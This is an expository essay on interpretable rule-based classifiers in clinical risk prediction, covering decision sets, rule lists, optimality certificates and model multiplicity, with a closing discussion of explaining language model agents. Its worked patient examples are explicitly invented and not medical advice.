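# Decision-set rules in clinical prediction and what they can show about explaining language model agents

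## What decision sets are, and what global and local explanation mean

A decision set is a classifier made of separate if-then rules. Given a patient's record, the rules might pick one of several diagnoses, or sort the patient into high or low risk of getting worse. Researchers consider decision sets interpretable, like rule lists and decision trees, because a person can read a small one in full and work out its answer by hand. Decision sets suit medicine because clinicians are accountable for their decisions, and because much of a patient's record already consists of named measurements such as age or blood pressure.

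Nobody can read a large language model or an agent built on one in this way, but people want explanations of both. How much we can learn from decision sets about explaining them depends on a few definitions, which are easiest to see in a model small enough to run by hand.

### Rules, and three patients

*Interpretable Decision Sets* (Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec, 2016) gives the definitions that much later work uses. A predicate is a true-or-false test on one input, such as "age is at least 50". A rule joins one or more predicates with "and" and assigns a label when all of them hold. A decision set is an unordered collection of rules, with a default label for cases that match no rule and a tie-breaking function for cases that match more than one. Lakkaraju and colleagues trained decision sets on bail records, school records and the medical records of about 150,000 patients with one of six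 diseases. In their experiments, either the default label or the tie-breaking function determined the label in between 14% and 22% of cases.

The example below is invented and is not medical advice. Its inputs are age in years, breaths per minute, oxygen saturation in percent, and blood lactate in millimoles per litre. Lactate tends to rise when tissues run short of oxygen.

- R1: if breathing rate is at least 25 and oxygen saturation is below 92, then high risk.
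- R2: if lactate is at least 4, then high risk.
- R3: if age is under 50 and breathing rate is below 20, then low risk.
- Default: low risk.

| Patient | Age | Breathing rate | Saturation | Lactate | Rules that match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 72 | 28 | 89 | 2 | R1 |
| B | 40 | 18 | 97 | 4.5 | R2 and R3 |
| C | 70 | 22 | 95 | 1.5 | none |

Patient A matches only R1, so the answer is high risk. Patient B matches one rule for high risk and one for low risk, so the printed rules do not determine an answer without a tie-break. Patient C matches no rule and is classified as low risk only by default.

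Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva (2025), in *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations*, call B's situation negative overlap: two rules with different labels can match the same input. To check for it, one asks whether the conditions of both rules can hold at once. Those of R2 and R3 can. Those of R1 and R3 cannot, since nobody breathes both at least 25 and fewer than 20 times a minute. R1 and R2 can overlap too, but they agree. Conflicts like B's are common in practice. Among rule sets that Siala and colleagues learned with Orange, a widely used toolkit, about half of the pairs of rules with different labels could overlap. (That is a share of rule pairs. The share of patients who land in a conflict may be much smaller.)

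### What "else" hides

A rule list, or decision list, removes such conflicts by putting the rules in order. Rivest (1987), in *Learning Decision Lists*, defined it as a sequence of tests, each paired with an answer. The list returns the answer for the first test that is true, and the last test is always true. A programmer would write it as "if, else if, else". Rivest suggested reading a list as a general pattern with exceptions, where the exceptions come first.

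Put the example in the order R1, R2, R3 and patient B is high risk, because R2 comes before R3. But R3 has changed its meaning. It now applies only to patients who failed both earlier rules, so in full it reads: not (breathing rate at least 25 and saturation below 92), and not (lactate at least 4), and age under 50, and breathing rate below 20. The first negation is idle here, since a breathing rate below 20 already excludes R1. The lactate condition does real work, although the word "lactate" appears nowhere in R3. In general, if the conditions in the list are $s_1, s_2, \dots$ and the labels are $c_1, c_2, \dots$, then rule $i$ really says

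$$\neg s_1 \wedge \neg s_2 \wedge \dots \wedge \neg s_{i-1} \wedge s_i \;\rightarrow\; c_i .$$

Move R3 above R2 and patient B becomes low risk, though no rule has changed by a word.

The list that Lakkaraju and colleagues printed for their medical data has the same problem. Its third rule assigns diabetes to patients aged 60 or over whose body mass index passes a threshold. Because the rule applies only when the first two do not, it also requires that the patient is not a smoker of 50 or over with a respiratory illness, and has no recorded risk of depression. When Lakkaraju and colleagues counted these inherited predicates, the rules in a list from a competing method averaged 8.46 predicates, against 3.17 in their decision set. The list had 11 rules and the set had 12. Part of that gap comes from counting inherited predicates. This is fair if the reader wants to know what one rule means,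 but it somewhat overstates a list's complexity if the reader only wants one patient's answer and finds a match near the top.

A reader can therefore interpret a rule in a set on its own, whereas interpreting a rule in a list requires reading all the rules before it. Yang and van Leeuwen (2022), in *Truly Unordered Probabilistic Rule Sets for Multi-class Classification*, object that most so-called rule sets lack this advantage because their tie-breaks rank the rules. Lakkaraju and colleagues used such a ranking in their experiments, choosing the matching rule with the best score on the training data. Yang and van Leeuwen imagine a patient who is labeled "flu" because of a fever, under a model in which a higher-ranked rule links blood in the stool to dysentery. The absence of blood is then part of the reason for the "flu" label, though the flu rule does not mention it. The same happens with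 patient B. If R3 outranks R2, then R2 really means "lactate at least 4, unless the patient is under 50 and breathing slower than 20". R1 is the only rule in the example that can be safely read on its own under any tie-break, because no rule with another label can match at the same time.

Yang and van Leeuwen attach probabilities to rules and, where two partly overlapping rules match a patient, estimate the risk from all training patients who match either. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 50 training patients matched R2 and 40 of them got worse, that 200 matched R3 and 10 got worse, and that nobody matched both. Patient B's estimated risk is then 50 out of 250, or 20%. Neither rule takes priority, but the larger group has more influence on the estimate, and a clinician looking at a lactate of 4.5 may not be satisfied with the result. Their learning method penalises pooling that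 fits the training data badly, but it can't detect a bad fit for patients like B when no training patient matched both rules.

The default, however, depends on the other rules no matter how ties are settled. Patient C's label means only that none of R1, R2 and R3 matched. Yang and van Leeuwen accept this as the one exception to their scheme. The problem grows when a method learns rules for only one class. *Probabilistic Truly Unordered Rule Sets* (2024) points out that every negative answer then depends on the negation of all the positive rules. R3 avoids this for some patients by giving a reason for the low-risk label, as it does for a 30-year-old with a normal lactate who breathes 14 times a minute.

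In a decision tree, each internal node holds a test, the result selects the next node, and the leaf at the end holds the answer. Every path from the top to a leaf amounts to a rule, and because each case follows exactly one path, a tree needs neither a tie-break nor a default. With R2 ranked above R3, the example becomes a tree that tests lactate first. If lactate is at least 4, the label is high risk. Otherwise, if breathing rate is below 25, the label is low risk. If neither holds, the label is high risk when saturation is below 92 and low risk when it is not. Patient A's path now includes "lactate below 4", which is not a condition in R1. The tree leaves out R3 because R3 only gave the label that the default would have given.

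Sets, lists and trees can all represent the same classifiers if their size is unlimited, but not if it is fixed. *An Algorithm for Identifying Interpretable Subgroups With Elevated Treatment Effects* (2025) notes that one can rewrite any tree as a rule set, but that a tree of limited depth cannot represent every rule set. How an algorithm finds good rules and balances their accuracy against their number and overlap is a separate problem.

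### Explaining a model and explaining an answer

A global explanation describes how a model behaves over all its inputs. A local explanation gives a reason for one output. For the example, the global explanation is the three rules together with the default and the tie-break, and "R1 matched" is a local explanation of patient A's label. Burkart and Huber (2020), in *A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning*, treat a local explanation as valid only for the case in question and its close neighbourhood. R1 offers more than that, since it holds for every patient who meets its two conditions, however old and whatever their lactate. (Logicians call such a set of input values a sufficient reason.)

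An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what the model does, whether or not the model is right. For example, a 30-year-old who has taken an opioid overdose and is barely breathing can match R3 and be classed as low risk, because a breathing rate of 6 is below 20. The prediction is badly wrong, but "low risk because of R3" is a faithful explanation of how the model reached it. In *Interpretable machine learning*, Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019) call the fit between model and world predictive accuracy, and the fit between explanation and model descriptive accuracy. A faithful explanation of a bad rule is valuable because a clinician can see the error and remove the rule.

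Faithfulness also differs from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, describe a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a reason, and assumes the model used that reason. They write that a plausible but unfaithful reason may be the worst case of all. They conclude that researchers should not test faithfulness by asking people whether an explanation looks good or by checking it against the correct answers, because both methods reward explanations that match what people expect. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, keeps this distinction and adds a separate measure, utility, which is whether an explanation helps its user.

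### A readable model and a fitted explanation

A decision set is both the model and its explanation. The common alternative is to keep a model that nobody can read and explain it with a second, simpler model called a surrogate. To build a surrogate, a researcher collects inputs, records the original model's answer to each, and trains a small tree or rule set to reproduce those answers rather than the true outcomes. A global surrogate covers the whole range of inputs, while a local surrogate covers only inputs close to one case.

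The usual score for a surrogate is its fidelity, the share of cases on which it agrees with the original. For an original model $b$, a surrogate $w$ and test cases $x_1, \dots, x_n$,

$$\text{fidelity} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[\,w(x_i) = b(x_i)\,\right],$$

where the bracket counts 1 for agreement and 0 otherwise. The result depends on where the cases come from. Take the three-rule model with R2 ranked above R3, pretend that nobody can read it, and fit the surrogate "high risk if lactate is at least 4, otherwise low risk". It agrees with the model on patients B and C and disagrees on A, so its fidelity on these three is two thirds. On a ward where no patient both breathes fast and has low saturation, its fidelity would be 100%, and nothing in the score would reveal that R1 exists.

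Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, makes the best-known case against relying on surrogates. A surrogate that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and the user doesn't know which cases it gets wrong. If agreement were perfect, Rudin argues, the surrogate could replace the model. Even a surrogate with high agreement can give the wrong reason for a prediction. Rudin describes a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal history but not race. Because both inputs correlate with race in the data, a surrogate that uses race could agree with the model quite often, yet it would explain predictions by a factor the model doesn't use. Changing only a person's recorded race could reveal the mistake, because the surrogate's prediction could change while the model's would not. Real data may contain few pairs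 of people who differ only in race, so a fidelity score can miss the mistake.

Jacovi and Goldberg agree that an approximation must fail somewhere, but they would still use one where it is faithful enough. They want researchers to establish how faithful an explanation is for particular tasks and regions of the input. That would answer much of Rudin's complaint about the unknown tenth, if researchers can identify those regions. Jacovi and Goldberg also warn that "inherently interpretable" is a claim that needs to be verified. Researchers once described attention weights this way, the numbers that show how strongly a neural network weights each word of its input, but later work cast doubt on the claim. A decision set is easy to check, because someone can apply the printed rules by hand and compare the results with the software's. The check could still fail if, for example, the software fills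 in a missing lactate value with the ward average before it applies R2, because the printed rules would then leave out part of the model.

### Language models and agents

A large language model is a neural network that generates text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. It usually samples each piece at random from the likely ones, so the same question can get different answers. A language model agent runs such a model in a loop. As *Phronix* (2026) describes it, the model proposes a step, the surrounding software carries it out with a tool such as a file search, and the result becomes part of the next input. The model retains nothing between calls. The simplest form of memory, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), is to feed the record of past steps back in. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) treats an agent's result as a function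 of its instructions, its data and a random term, which covers chance in the model's responses and possibly in its tools.

Neither a language model nor an agent built on one comes with a fixed list of predicates. Rivest could assume a given set of attributes, each with a settled meaning, that was sufficient to define the concept. A decision set for patients likewise starts from columns that are already named. A language model may instead receive a nurse's note such as "72, puffing away, sats 89 on air". Anyone writing rules must decide that "puffing away" counts as fast breathing, and can't be sure that the model's answer depends on fast breathing rather than on the wording. An agent's input also includes whatever its tools have returned so far, so the number of conditions a rule could test grows as the agent works.

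The three-rule model consists entirely of its rules, default and tie-break, so anyone who has them can trace all three patients' labels without trusting anyone else. Rules that a researcher extracts from a language model may look just the same. Which of the guarantees still hold when the model itself isn't made of rules?

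## How rule models are learned from patient data

A reader can work out what a rule model does from its printed rules, but not where the rules came from or whether better ones exist. The learning algorithm has to choose the rules from an enormous number of possibilities. With 100 candidate conditions, there are about 9 billion ordered lists of five. Most algorithms therefore collect a manageable pool of conditions first and then search it for a good combination. They differ mainly in their criteria for a good combination and in what can be proved about the result.

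### Collecting candidate conditions

Lakkaraju and colleagues collect their pool with Apriori, a standard algorithm for finding combinations that occur often. Apriori starts from single predicates and keeps those that hold for at least a chosen number of patients. It joins these into pairs, keeps the pairs that meet the same minimum, joins those into triples, and so on. It can skip any combination with a rare part, since "smoker and over 60" cannot be more common than "smoker". Each combination it keeps is called an itemset. The learner then pairs every itemset with every class, so 100 itemsets and six diseases give 600 candidate rules.

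Lakkaraju and colleagues set the frequency threshold at 1% of the data, or about 1,500 of their 150,743 patients. A pattern that matches only 400 patients with a rare leukemia therefore cannot enter any rule, however reliable it is. Zhang and Gionis (2020), in *Diverse Rule Sets*, object more broadly that frequent combinations are mostly well known and redundant, and may not separate the classes at all. Their learner draws candidate rules at random, favouring those that match many patients in one class and few who belong to another class or already match a rule.

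Researchers also have to choose cut-points for numeric variables such as age before the mining starts, and the choice affects how readable the rules are. One rule from Lakkaraju and colleagues predicts lung cancer if the patient has a recorded risk of it and "Blood-Pressure ≥ 0.3". Clinicians don't measure blood pressure on that scale, so they would have to convert the threshold back to standard units before using the rule.

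### An objective with seven terms

Let $N$ be the number of patients, $S$ the pool of itemsets, $C$ the set of classes and $L_{\max}$ the length of the longest candidate rule. The cover of a rule is the set of training patients who match it, and its incorrect cover is the part of that set whose true class differs from the rule's label. Lakkaraju and colleagues score a decision set $R$ on seven quantities:

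$$
\begin{aligned}
f_1(R) &= |S| - \text{number of rules in } R\\
f_2(R) &= L_{\max}\,|S| - \text{total number of predicates in } R\\
f_3(R) &= N|S|^2 - \sum_{i<j,\; c_i = c_j} |\mathrm{cover}(r_i)\cap \mathrm{cover}(r_j)|\\
f_4(R) &= N|S|^2 - \sum_{i<j,\; c_i \neq c_j} |\mathrm{cover}(r_i)\cap \mathrm{cover}(r_j)|\\
f_5(R) &= \text{number of classes with at least one rule}\\
f_6(R) &= N|S| - \sum_{r\in R} |\text{incorrect-cover}(r)|\\
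f_7(R) &= \text{number of patients whom at least one rule labels correctly}
\end{aligned}
$$

The learner looks for the set with the largest weighted sum $\lambda_1 f_1 + \dots + \lambda_7 f_7$, with nonnegative weights. The terms $f_1$ and $f_2$ favour brevity, $f_3$ and $f_4$ favour little overlap, $f_5$ favours giving rare classes a rule of their own, and $f_6$ and $f_7$ favour precision and recall. In the earlier three-rule example, patient B adds 1 to the overlap count in $f_4$, because R2 and R3 both match B and disagree. The large constants at the front keep each term from going negative.

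(The printed formulas sum over $i \le j$, which would make every rule overlap with itself. That looks like a slip. Taken literally with equal weights, it would make the empty rule set the best possible answer, since each rule would lose at least as many points for covering patients as it could gain by labelling them correctly.)

None of the seven terms measures the accuracy of the finished classifier. A patient counts towards $f_7$ if any matching rule is right, even if the tie-break picks a different rule. No term counts mistakes made by the default label. The overlap terms count only training patients, so two rules that share no patients in training can still conflict over a later patient. The classifier's accuracy affects training only through the weights on the terms, which Lakkaraju and colleagues tune on a held-out 5% of the data.

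### Smooth local search

Finding the best rule set exactly is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. But the objective is submodular, which means that adding a rule to a set never gains more than adding the same rule to a subset of it. For example, a second rule for patients who already have a correct one adds nothing to $f_7$. Approximate methods with proven bounds exist for such functions, and Lakkaraju and colleagues use one called smooth local search. It starts with an empty working set $A$ and proceeds as follows.

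1. Draw many random rule sets in which each member of $A$ appears with probability 2/3 and every other candidate with probability 1/3.
2. For each candidate rule, use these random sets to estimate how much the score changes on average when the rule is present rather than absent.
3. Add a rule to $A$ if its average effect is clearly positive, or remove one if its effect is clearly negative. Then estimate everything again.
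4. When no rule qualifies for either change, return a random rule set drawn around $A$.

The algorithm runs twice with different settings for the last step and keeps the better result. That result's expected score is at least about 2/5 of the best possible. Lakkaraju and colleagues call it "a globally near-optimal set of rules".

### What the 2/5 guarantee is worth

The following calculation is the author's own and uses invented values: 1,000 patients, 100 itemsets of at most three predicates, six classes, and a weight of 1 on every term. The table compares the empty rule set, which gives every patient the default label, with an upper limit for any rule set.

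| Term | Empty rule set | Upper limit for any rule set |
|---|---|---|
| $f_1$, few rules | 100 | 100 |
| $f_2$, short rules | 300 | 300 |
| $f_3$, overlap within a class | 10,000,000 | 10,000,000 |
| $f_4$, overlap between classes | 10,000,000 | 10,000,000 |
| $f_5$, classes with a rule | 0 | 6 |
| $f_6$, precision | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| $f_7$, recall | 0 | 1,000 |
| Total | 20,100,400 | 20,101,406 |

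The constants in the overlap terms alone add up to 20 million, and an empty set receives all of it because it has no overlaps. Class coverage and recall, the only terms that reward having rules, add at most 1,006. The empty set therefore reaches at least 99.995% of the best possible score, well above the guaranteed 40%. Zhang and Gionis point out that a randomised method can guarantee half of the optimum for this type of objective, but the empty set exceeds that too, so a better algorithm does not help.

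Unequal weights change the result only if they are very unequal. Leaving out the small terms, the empty set can fall below 2/5 of the optimum only when

$$\lambda_7 > 1.5\left[(\lambda_3+\lambda_4)\,|S|^2 + \lambda_6\,|S|\right].$$

With 100 itemsets and a weight of 1 elsewhere, the guarantee is meaningful only if recall has a weight above roughly 30,150. The number of patients cancels out, so more data does not help, while a larger pool of conditions raises the required weight. If both overlap weights are zero, a recall weight just above 150 is enough, but then nothing discourages overlap. Weights used in practice can be far from these figures. A team that ran the method as a baseline in 2026 drew every weight from the range 1 to 500. At the sizes in this example, no combination from that range makes the guarantee meaningful.

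Adding the same constants to every score does not change which rule set is best, but it distorts the ratio between a rule set's score and the best score. The 2/5 bound applies to that ratio, so it is no evidence that the search found a good rule set. The search could still find one, and experiments can show whether it did.

The last step of the search raises a separate doubt. In one run, each candidate outside $A$ enters the final answer with probability 1/3, so with 600 candidates the answer has at least 200 rules on average. The other run returns exactly the candidates outside $A$. A published set of 12 rules therefore implies a very small pool of candidates, a working set $A$ that contains nearly all of them, or a search that differs from the printed one. Filip and Kliegr (2019) rewrote the software in *PyIDS* and mention that the original code also offers a deterministic local search.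 They found that repeated runs of the randomised version can return quite different rule sets. Their version was much faster than the original but still could not handle open datasets as large as those Lakkaraju and colleagues report, and Filip and Kliegr could not explain why.

### Results on 150,743 patients

The medical test used records from a web-based health record company. Every patient had asthma, diabetes, depression, lung cancer, leukemia or myelofibrosis (a rare blood cancer), and the task was to predict which. Lakkaraju and colleagues measured the area under the ROC curve, or AUC. For two classes, this is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with the disease a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing scores 50 and a perfect ranking scores 100. Because there were six diseases, they averaged the AUC over the classes.

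| Method | AUC | Rules | Mean predicates per rule | Cases with no rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretable decision set | 61.19 | 12 | 3.17 | 13% |
| The same, brevity not rewarded | 63.64 | 14 | 6.88 | 13% |
| Bayesian rule list | 59.18 | 11 | 8.46 | 18% |
| CN2, an older greedy rule learner | 64.78 | 38 | 9.78 | 14% |
| Logistic regression | 60.02 | | | |
| Random forest, 50 trees | 63.92 | | | |
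| Gradient boosting, 50 trees | 64.21 | | | |

No method did well here. The best AUC belongs to CN2, which also learns rules, so the rule format as such cost no accuracy. Short rules did. Once Lakkaraju and colleagues removed $f_1$ and $f_2$ from the objective, the AUC rose by 2.45 points, which is most of the gap to the random forest, and the rules became about twice as long. Whether three predicates instead of seven are worth two and a half points is a question for the people who will read the rules. (In the same paper, readers answered questions about the decision set faster and more accurately than about the Bayesian list.)

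Removing other terms had the expected effects. Without the precision term the AUC fell to 51.26, and without the recall term to 53.38, both close to guessing. Without the class term, the set lost its only rule for myelofibrosis. The set in the first row has 12 rules and leaves 13% of cases uncovered, partly because of the tuning. Lakkaraju and colleagues accepted only weights that gave at most 15 rules, left at most 15% of cases uncovered and kept overlap below a limit. These limits probably did more to make the set readable than the guarantee did.

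Results from other teams suggest that the tuning is fragile. Filip and Kliegr attribute part of the problem to the seven terms having such different scales that a user cannot tell what a given weight will do. Zhang and Gionis ran the method on a dataset called "cardio", with 2,126 records in three classes, and got three one-predicate rules with an AUC of 0.50. They report no result for it on two larger datasets. Their own learner reached 0.78 on "cardio", but it needed 48 rules with more than nine predicates each, which few people would find readable.

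Their objective avoids the problem with the constants. It adds up how well each rule separates the classes and how different the rules are from each other, so an empty set scores zero. This makes a guarantee of half the optimum somewhat informative, although it applies only to the rules that the algorithm has sampled.

### Making coverage the target

A 13% gap matters because patients whom no rule covers get only the default label. *Learning High Coverage Discriminative Parsimonious Rulesets* (Antony, Sankaran and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger gaps. Across 12 datasets, the 2016 method's rules covered 35% of test cases on average, and only 6% on one dataset. Tuning may partly explain the difference from the original 87%, because the 2026 team drew the weights from 1 to 500 and does not mention a limit on uncovered cases.

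Antony and colleagues maximise coverage within limits set by the user, rather than weighing seven terms against each other. The user sets a minimum accuracy for each rule, a maximum number of predicates, a maximum number of rules, and a maximum share of one rule's patients that another rule may also match. A hospital can discuss a minimum accuracy of 80% much more easily than a value for $\lambda_6$. Their main algorithm draws a graph that links pairs of rules with too much overlap. It picks the rule that covers the most patients, deletes the rules that this choice makes redundant, and repeats.

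Average coverage was 97%, and accuracy was 85%, compared with 82% for the 2016 method. One of the tests was a dementia screener, learned from the cognitive test results of about 145,000 people at American Alzheimer's centres. Its 11 rules covered 98% of test cases and matched a random forest's accuracy of 87%, but the screener had not yet been clinically validated. Antony and colleagues also prove a lower bound on coverage, which isn't trivial because an empty rule set would cover nobody. The bound is hardly needed, though, because the measured 97% is already close to the maximum. The higher coverage may come with more overlap between rules. They tried limits that let another rule match between 40% and 80% of a rule's patients, but they don't report how much the rules in the final sets overlap. A patient who previously matched no rule may now match several, and the user still has to choose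 how to break the tie.

### Bayesian rule lists and the risk of stroke

Rule lists avoid ties. The best-known medical example predicts strokes in patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Doctors often estimate this risk with the CHADS2 score, which gives one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and an age of 75 or more, and two points for an earlier stroke or a similar event. In *Interpretable classifiers using rules and Bayesian analysis*, Letham, Rudin and colleagues (2015) set out to learn a replacement from data that would be just as easy to use.

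The data came from the insurance records of 12,586 Medicaid patients with atrial fibrillation, of whom 1,786 (14%) had a stroke within a year of the diagnosis. The inputs were age, sex, and the presence or absence of 4,146 drugs and medical conditions. Mining with a 10% support threshold and at most two predicates per rule condition produced about 2,200 candidate conditions.

The Bayesian part is the way of scoring a list. Before seeing any data, the method assigns each list a prior probability, which is highest for lists with about as many rules and predicates as the user asks for. Letham and colleagues asked for three rules with one predicate each. The likelihood then measures how well the list sorts patients into groups with clearly different stroke rates. Multiplying the two gives the posterior probability, up to a constant:

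$$p(\text{list} \mid \text{data}) \;\propto\; p(\text{data} \mid \text{list})\; p(\text{list}).$$

There are too many possible lists to score them all, so the algorithm samples them. At each step it proposes to move, add or remove one rule, then accepts or rejects the change at random, with the odds set so that in the long run it visits each list in proportion to its posterior probability. From the lists visited, Letham and colleagues chose the most probable of those with roughly average length.

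Every rule in the list carries a risk instead of a label. The risk is the stroke rate among the training patients who reach the rule, after adding one imaginary patient with a stroke and one without. If 50 patients reach a rule and 40 of them have strokes, the estimate is 41/52, or 79%. The correction is tiny for large groups and keeps small ones from producing risks of exactly 0% or 100%. One of the learned lists reads:

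- If hemiplegia (paralysis of one side of the body) and age over 60, then 58.9%.
- Else if cerebrovascular disorder, then 47.8%.
- Else if transient ischaemic attack (a "mini-stroke"), then 23.8%.
- Else if a narrowed or blocked carotid artery without infarction, then 15.8%.
- Else if altered state of consciousness and age over 60, then 16.0%.
- Else if age is 70 or less, then 4.6%.
- Else 8.7%.

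Letham and colleagues trained on four fifths of the patients and tested on the remaining fifth, repeating this until each fifth had been used for testing. They report AUC on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Method | Mean AUC |
|---|---|
| CHA2DS2-VASc, a newer version of CHADS2 | 0.677 |
| Decision trees (CART and C5.0) | 0.704 |
| CHADS2 | 0.721 |
| Single Bayesian rule list | 0.756 |
| Logistic regression | 0.767 |
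| Random forest | 0.774 |
| Average over all sampled lists | 0.775 |

A list that fits on a card beat CHADS2, the score in clinical use, and came within 0.02 of the random forest. The comparison somewhat favours the list, because it was learned from the same database that supplied the test patients, whereas CHADS2 was used unchanged from a study of 1,733 people on Medicare. When Letham and colleagues analysed men separately, the list scored 0.738 against 0.730 for CHADS2, and the spread between test parts was several times larger than that difference. Among women the difference was larger, at 0.747 against 0.717.

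The last row of the table shows that averaging the predictions of all the sampled lists was as accurate as a random forest. But nobody can read thousands of lists, and Letham and colleagues say the averaged classifier is no longer interpretable. They suggest predicting with the average and showing the user a few individual lists as examples. That would bring back the problem with surrogates, because the lists shown would not be the model that made the prediction.

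### Lists in which the risk must fall

In the stroke list, the fifth rule carries a slightly higher risk than the fourth, and the last group has nearly twice the risk of the group before it. A doctor looking for the patients at highest risk therefore cannot read from the top and stop partway. In *Falling Rule Lists*, Wang and Rudin (2014) require that the risk never rise from one rule to the next.

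The model's parameters are defined so that the estimated risk can never increase from one rule to the next down the list. The default group, at the bottom, gets a positive number $K$, and each step up the list multiplies the number by a factor of at least 1. A number $v$ is then converted to the risk $v/(1+v)$. For example, if $K$ is 0.01, the default risk is about 1%, and if the first factor is 5, the rule just above the default has a risk of about 4.8%.

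Wang and Rudin tested the method on about 8,000 hospital patients, predicting who would be readmitted within 30 days. Patients with bed sores who had missed appointments are at the top of the list, with a readmission rate of 33%. The 3,031 patients who match no rule are at the bottom, with a rate of 0.9%. The AUC was 0.80, compared with 0.79 for a random forest and 0.82 for logistic regression, so the restriction barely affected performance. The gap was larger on a public dataset of spam emails, where falling rule lists had an AUC of 0.91 and the random forest had 0.97.

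### Certificates of optimality

Wang and Rudin, like Letham and colleagues, search at random and stop after a set effort, so a better list may always have escaped them. CORELS, short for Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists, closes that gap for small problems. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, score a list $d$ with $K$ rules (not counting the default) by

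$$R(d) = \text{share of training cases that } d \text{ gets wrong} + \lambda K,$$

and look for the lowest score. With $\lambda = 0.01$, an extra rule has to correct more than 1% of the training cases to pay for itself.

The algorithm builds lists from the top down and discards beginnings that cannot lead to a better list. Suppose the best complete list so far scores 0.20, and a beginning of three rules already misclassifies 18% of all cases. Later rules cannot correct those mistakes, because the first matching rule in a list decides each case. Every list with this beginning therefore scores at least 0.21, which is 0.18 for the mistakes plus 0.03 for the three rules. The algorithm can discard all of these lists, perhaps millions, without examining them. It also discards any beginning whose rules, in another order, capture the same cases with fewer mistakes. When no beginnings remain to examine,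 the best list found is provably optimal.

A related theorem shows that each rule in an optimal list must decide at least a fraction $\lambda$ of the cases, since deleting a rule that decides fewer would improve the score. Mining with a threshold of $\lambda$ therefore excludes no rule that an optimal list could use. A rare condition can still be left out, but because of the explicit penalty per rule rather than a separate technical setting.

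On problems with hundreds of candidate rules and thousands of cases, CORELS usually found the optimal list within seconds and needed about ten minutes to prove it was optimal. The cases came from criminal justice, so the results are only indirect evidence about medicine. For predicting rearrest within two years, a list of three rules using age, sex and prior offences was about as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use. *An Optimization Approach to Learning Falling Rule Lists* (2017) applies the same kind of reasoning to lists with falling risk and derives a lower bound for every list that starts with a given sequence of rules.

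Logic solvers can provide similar certificates for decision sets. A SAT solver takes a logical formula and either finds values that make it true or proves that none exist. A researcher can write a formula that is true only if some set of $k$ rules classifies all the training data correctly. The smallest $k$ with a solution is the smallest possible number of rules. *Computing Optimal Decision Sets with SAT* (2020) minimises the total size of the set instead, which can give a different answer. For example, three rules of two predicates each are shorter in total than two rules of six. The earlier method, which minimises the number of rules first, produces larger sets but can handle larger problems. In *A Scalable Two Stage Approach to Computing Optimal Decision Sets*, Ignatiev, Lam and colleagues (2021) list possible rules one at a time, then find the smallest selection that covers all the cases.

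Perfect agreement with the training data is an odd goal for predicting clinical risk. It is possible only if patients with identical records always have the same outcome, and in the stroke data some surely had different ones. CORELS allows errors but penalizes them, which suits patient data better.

All these certificates hold only for the training data, the chosen conditions and cut-points, and the chosen penalty per rule. A list that is optimal for last year's patients may do worse than another list on next year's patients.

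### Many good models

More than one rule list can be optimal. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients get worse. The rule "lactate at least 4" matches 60 of those and 20 others, and so does the rule "systolic blood pressure below 90". As one-rule lists with a low-risk default, both get 6% of patients wrong and have the same length and score. CORELS would return one of them, and its certificate of optimality would be correct for either. If 60 patients match both rules, another 40 match only one, and their label depends on which list the hospital received.

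The Rashomon set is the collection of all models that perform almost as well as the best one. It is named after Akira Kurosawa's film, in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. For rule lists, it contains every list $d$ with $R(d) \le R(d^*) + \varepsilon$, where $d^*$ is an optimal list and $\varepsilon$ is the extra loss one is willing to accept. *Computing the Collection of Good Models for Rule Lists* (2022) extends CORELS to compute this set exactly. The extended algorithm prunes less than CORELS, because it can discard the opening rules of a list only if every list that starts with them scores worse than the best by more than $\varepsilon$.

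Signs of such multiplicity appear throughout the work on patient data. Letham and colleagues call a list they learned from the Titanic's passenger records "possibly one of many such lists". The five lists they learned from different portions of the stroke data shared many conditions but were not identical. Filip and Kliegr's results are more worrying because their decision sets changed from run to run, although an unreliable search could be part of the cause.

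Wang and Rudin see this abundance of models as an advantage. If many models are about equally accurate, a readable one is likely to be among them, which would explain why such severe restrictions often reduce accuracy so little. This is also the best reply to anyone who assumes that accuracy requires a black box. But the more rival models there are, the less we can conclude from a particular condition appearing in the chosen one. A learned rule describes the model exactly, but it may not describe the disease.

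Even a condition that appeared in every good model could be a marker rather than a cause. Hemiplegia ranks first in the stroke list because it often results from an earlier stroke, and missed appointments may predict readmission even if reminding patients about appointments does nothing to prevent it. Angelino and colleagues warn against basing policy on CORELS models because the models are predictive, not causal. One rule in the decision set that Lakkaraju and colleagues published assigns depression to uninsured patients whose body mass index and blood pressure are above certain thresholds. The rule separates patients with depression from patients with asthma, diabetes or cancer, but the data include no healthy people for comparison, so we can't tell whether the rule has anything to do with depression itself.

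## What a rule guarantees about a single prediction

The rule that matched a patient looks like the reason for the prediction, but it can mislead a clinician about other patients. *Computing Optimal Decision Sets with SAT* lists explanation as an advantage of decision sets, because one can explain a decision by pointing to a single rule whose conditions hold. A clinician who hears "high risk, because lactate is at least 4" will probably infer that every patient with such a lactate is high risk, which can be wrong even in the three-rule example.

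### Sufficient reasons and contrastive reasons

Write the model as a function $\kappa$ that gives every possible patient exactly one label. Suppose that a patient has the input values $v_1, \dots, v_m$ and that the model's label is $c$. In the definition that Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2023), in *No silver bullet*, use, a set $X$ of inputs is a sufficient reason for this label if

$$\forall x:\ \Big(\bigwedge_{i \in X} x_i = v_i\Big) \rightarrow \kappa(x) = c .$$

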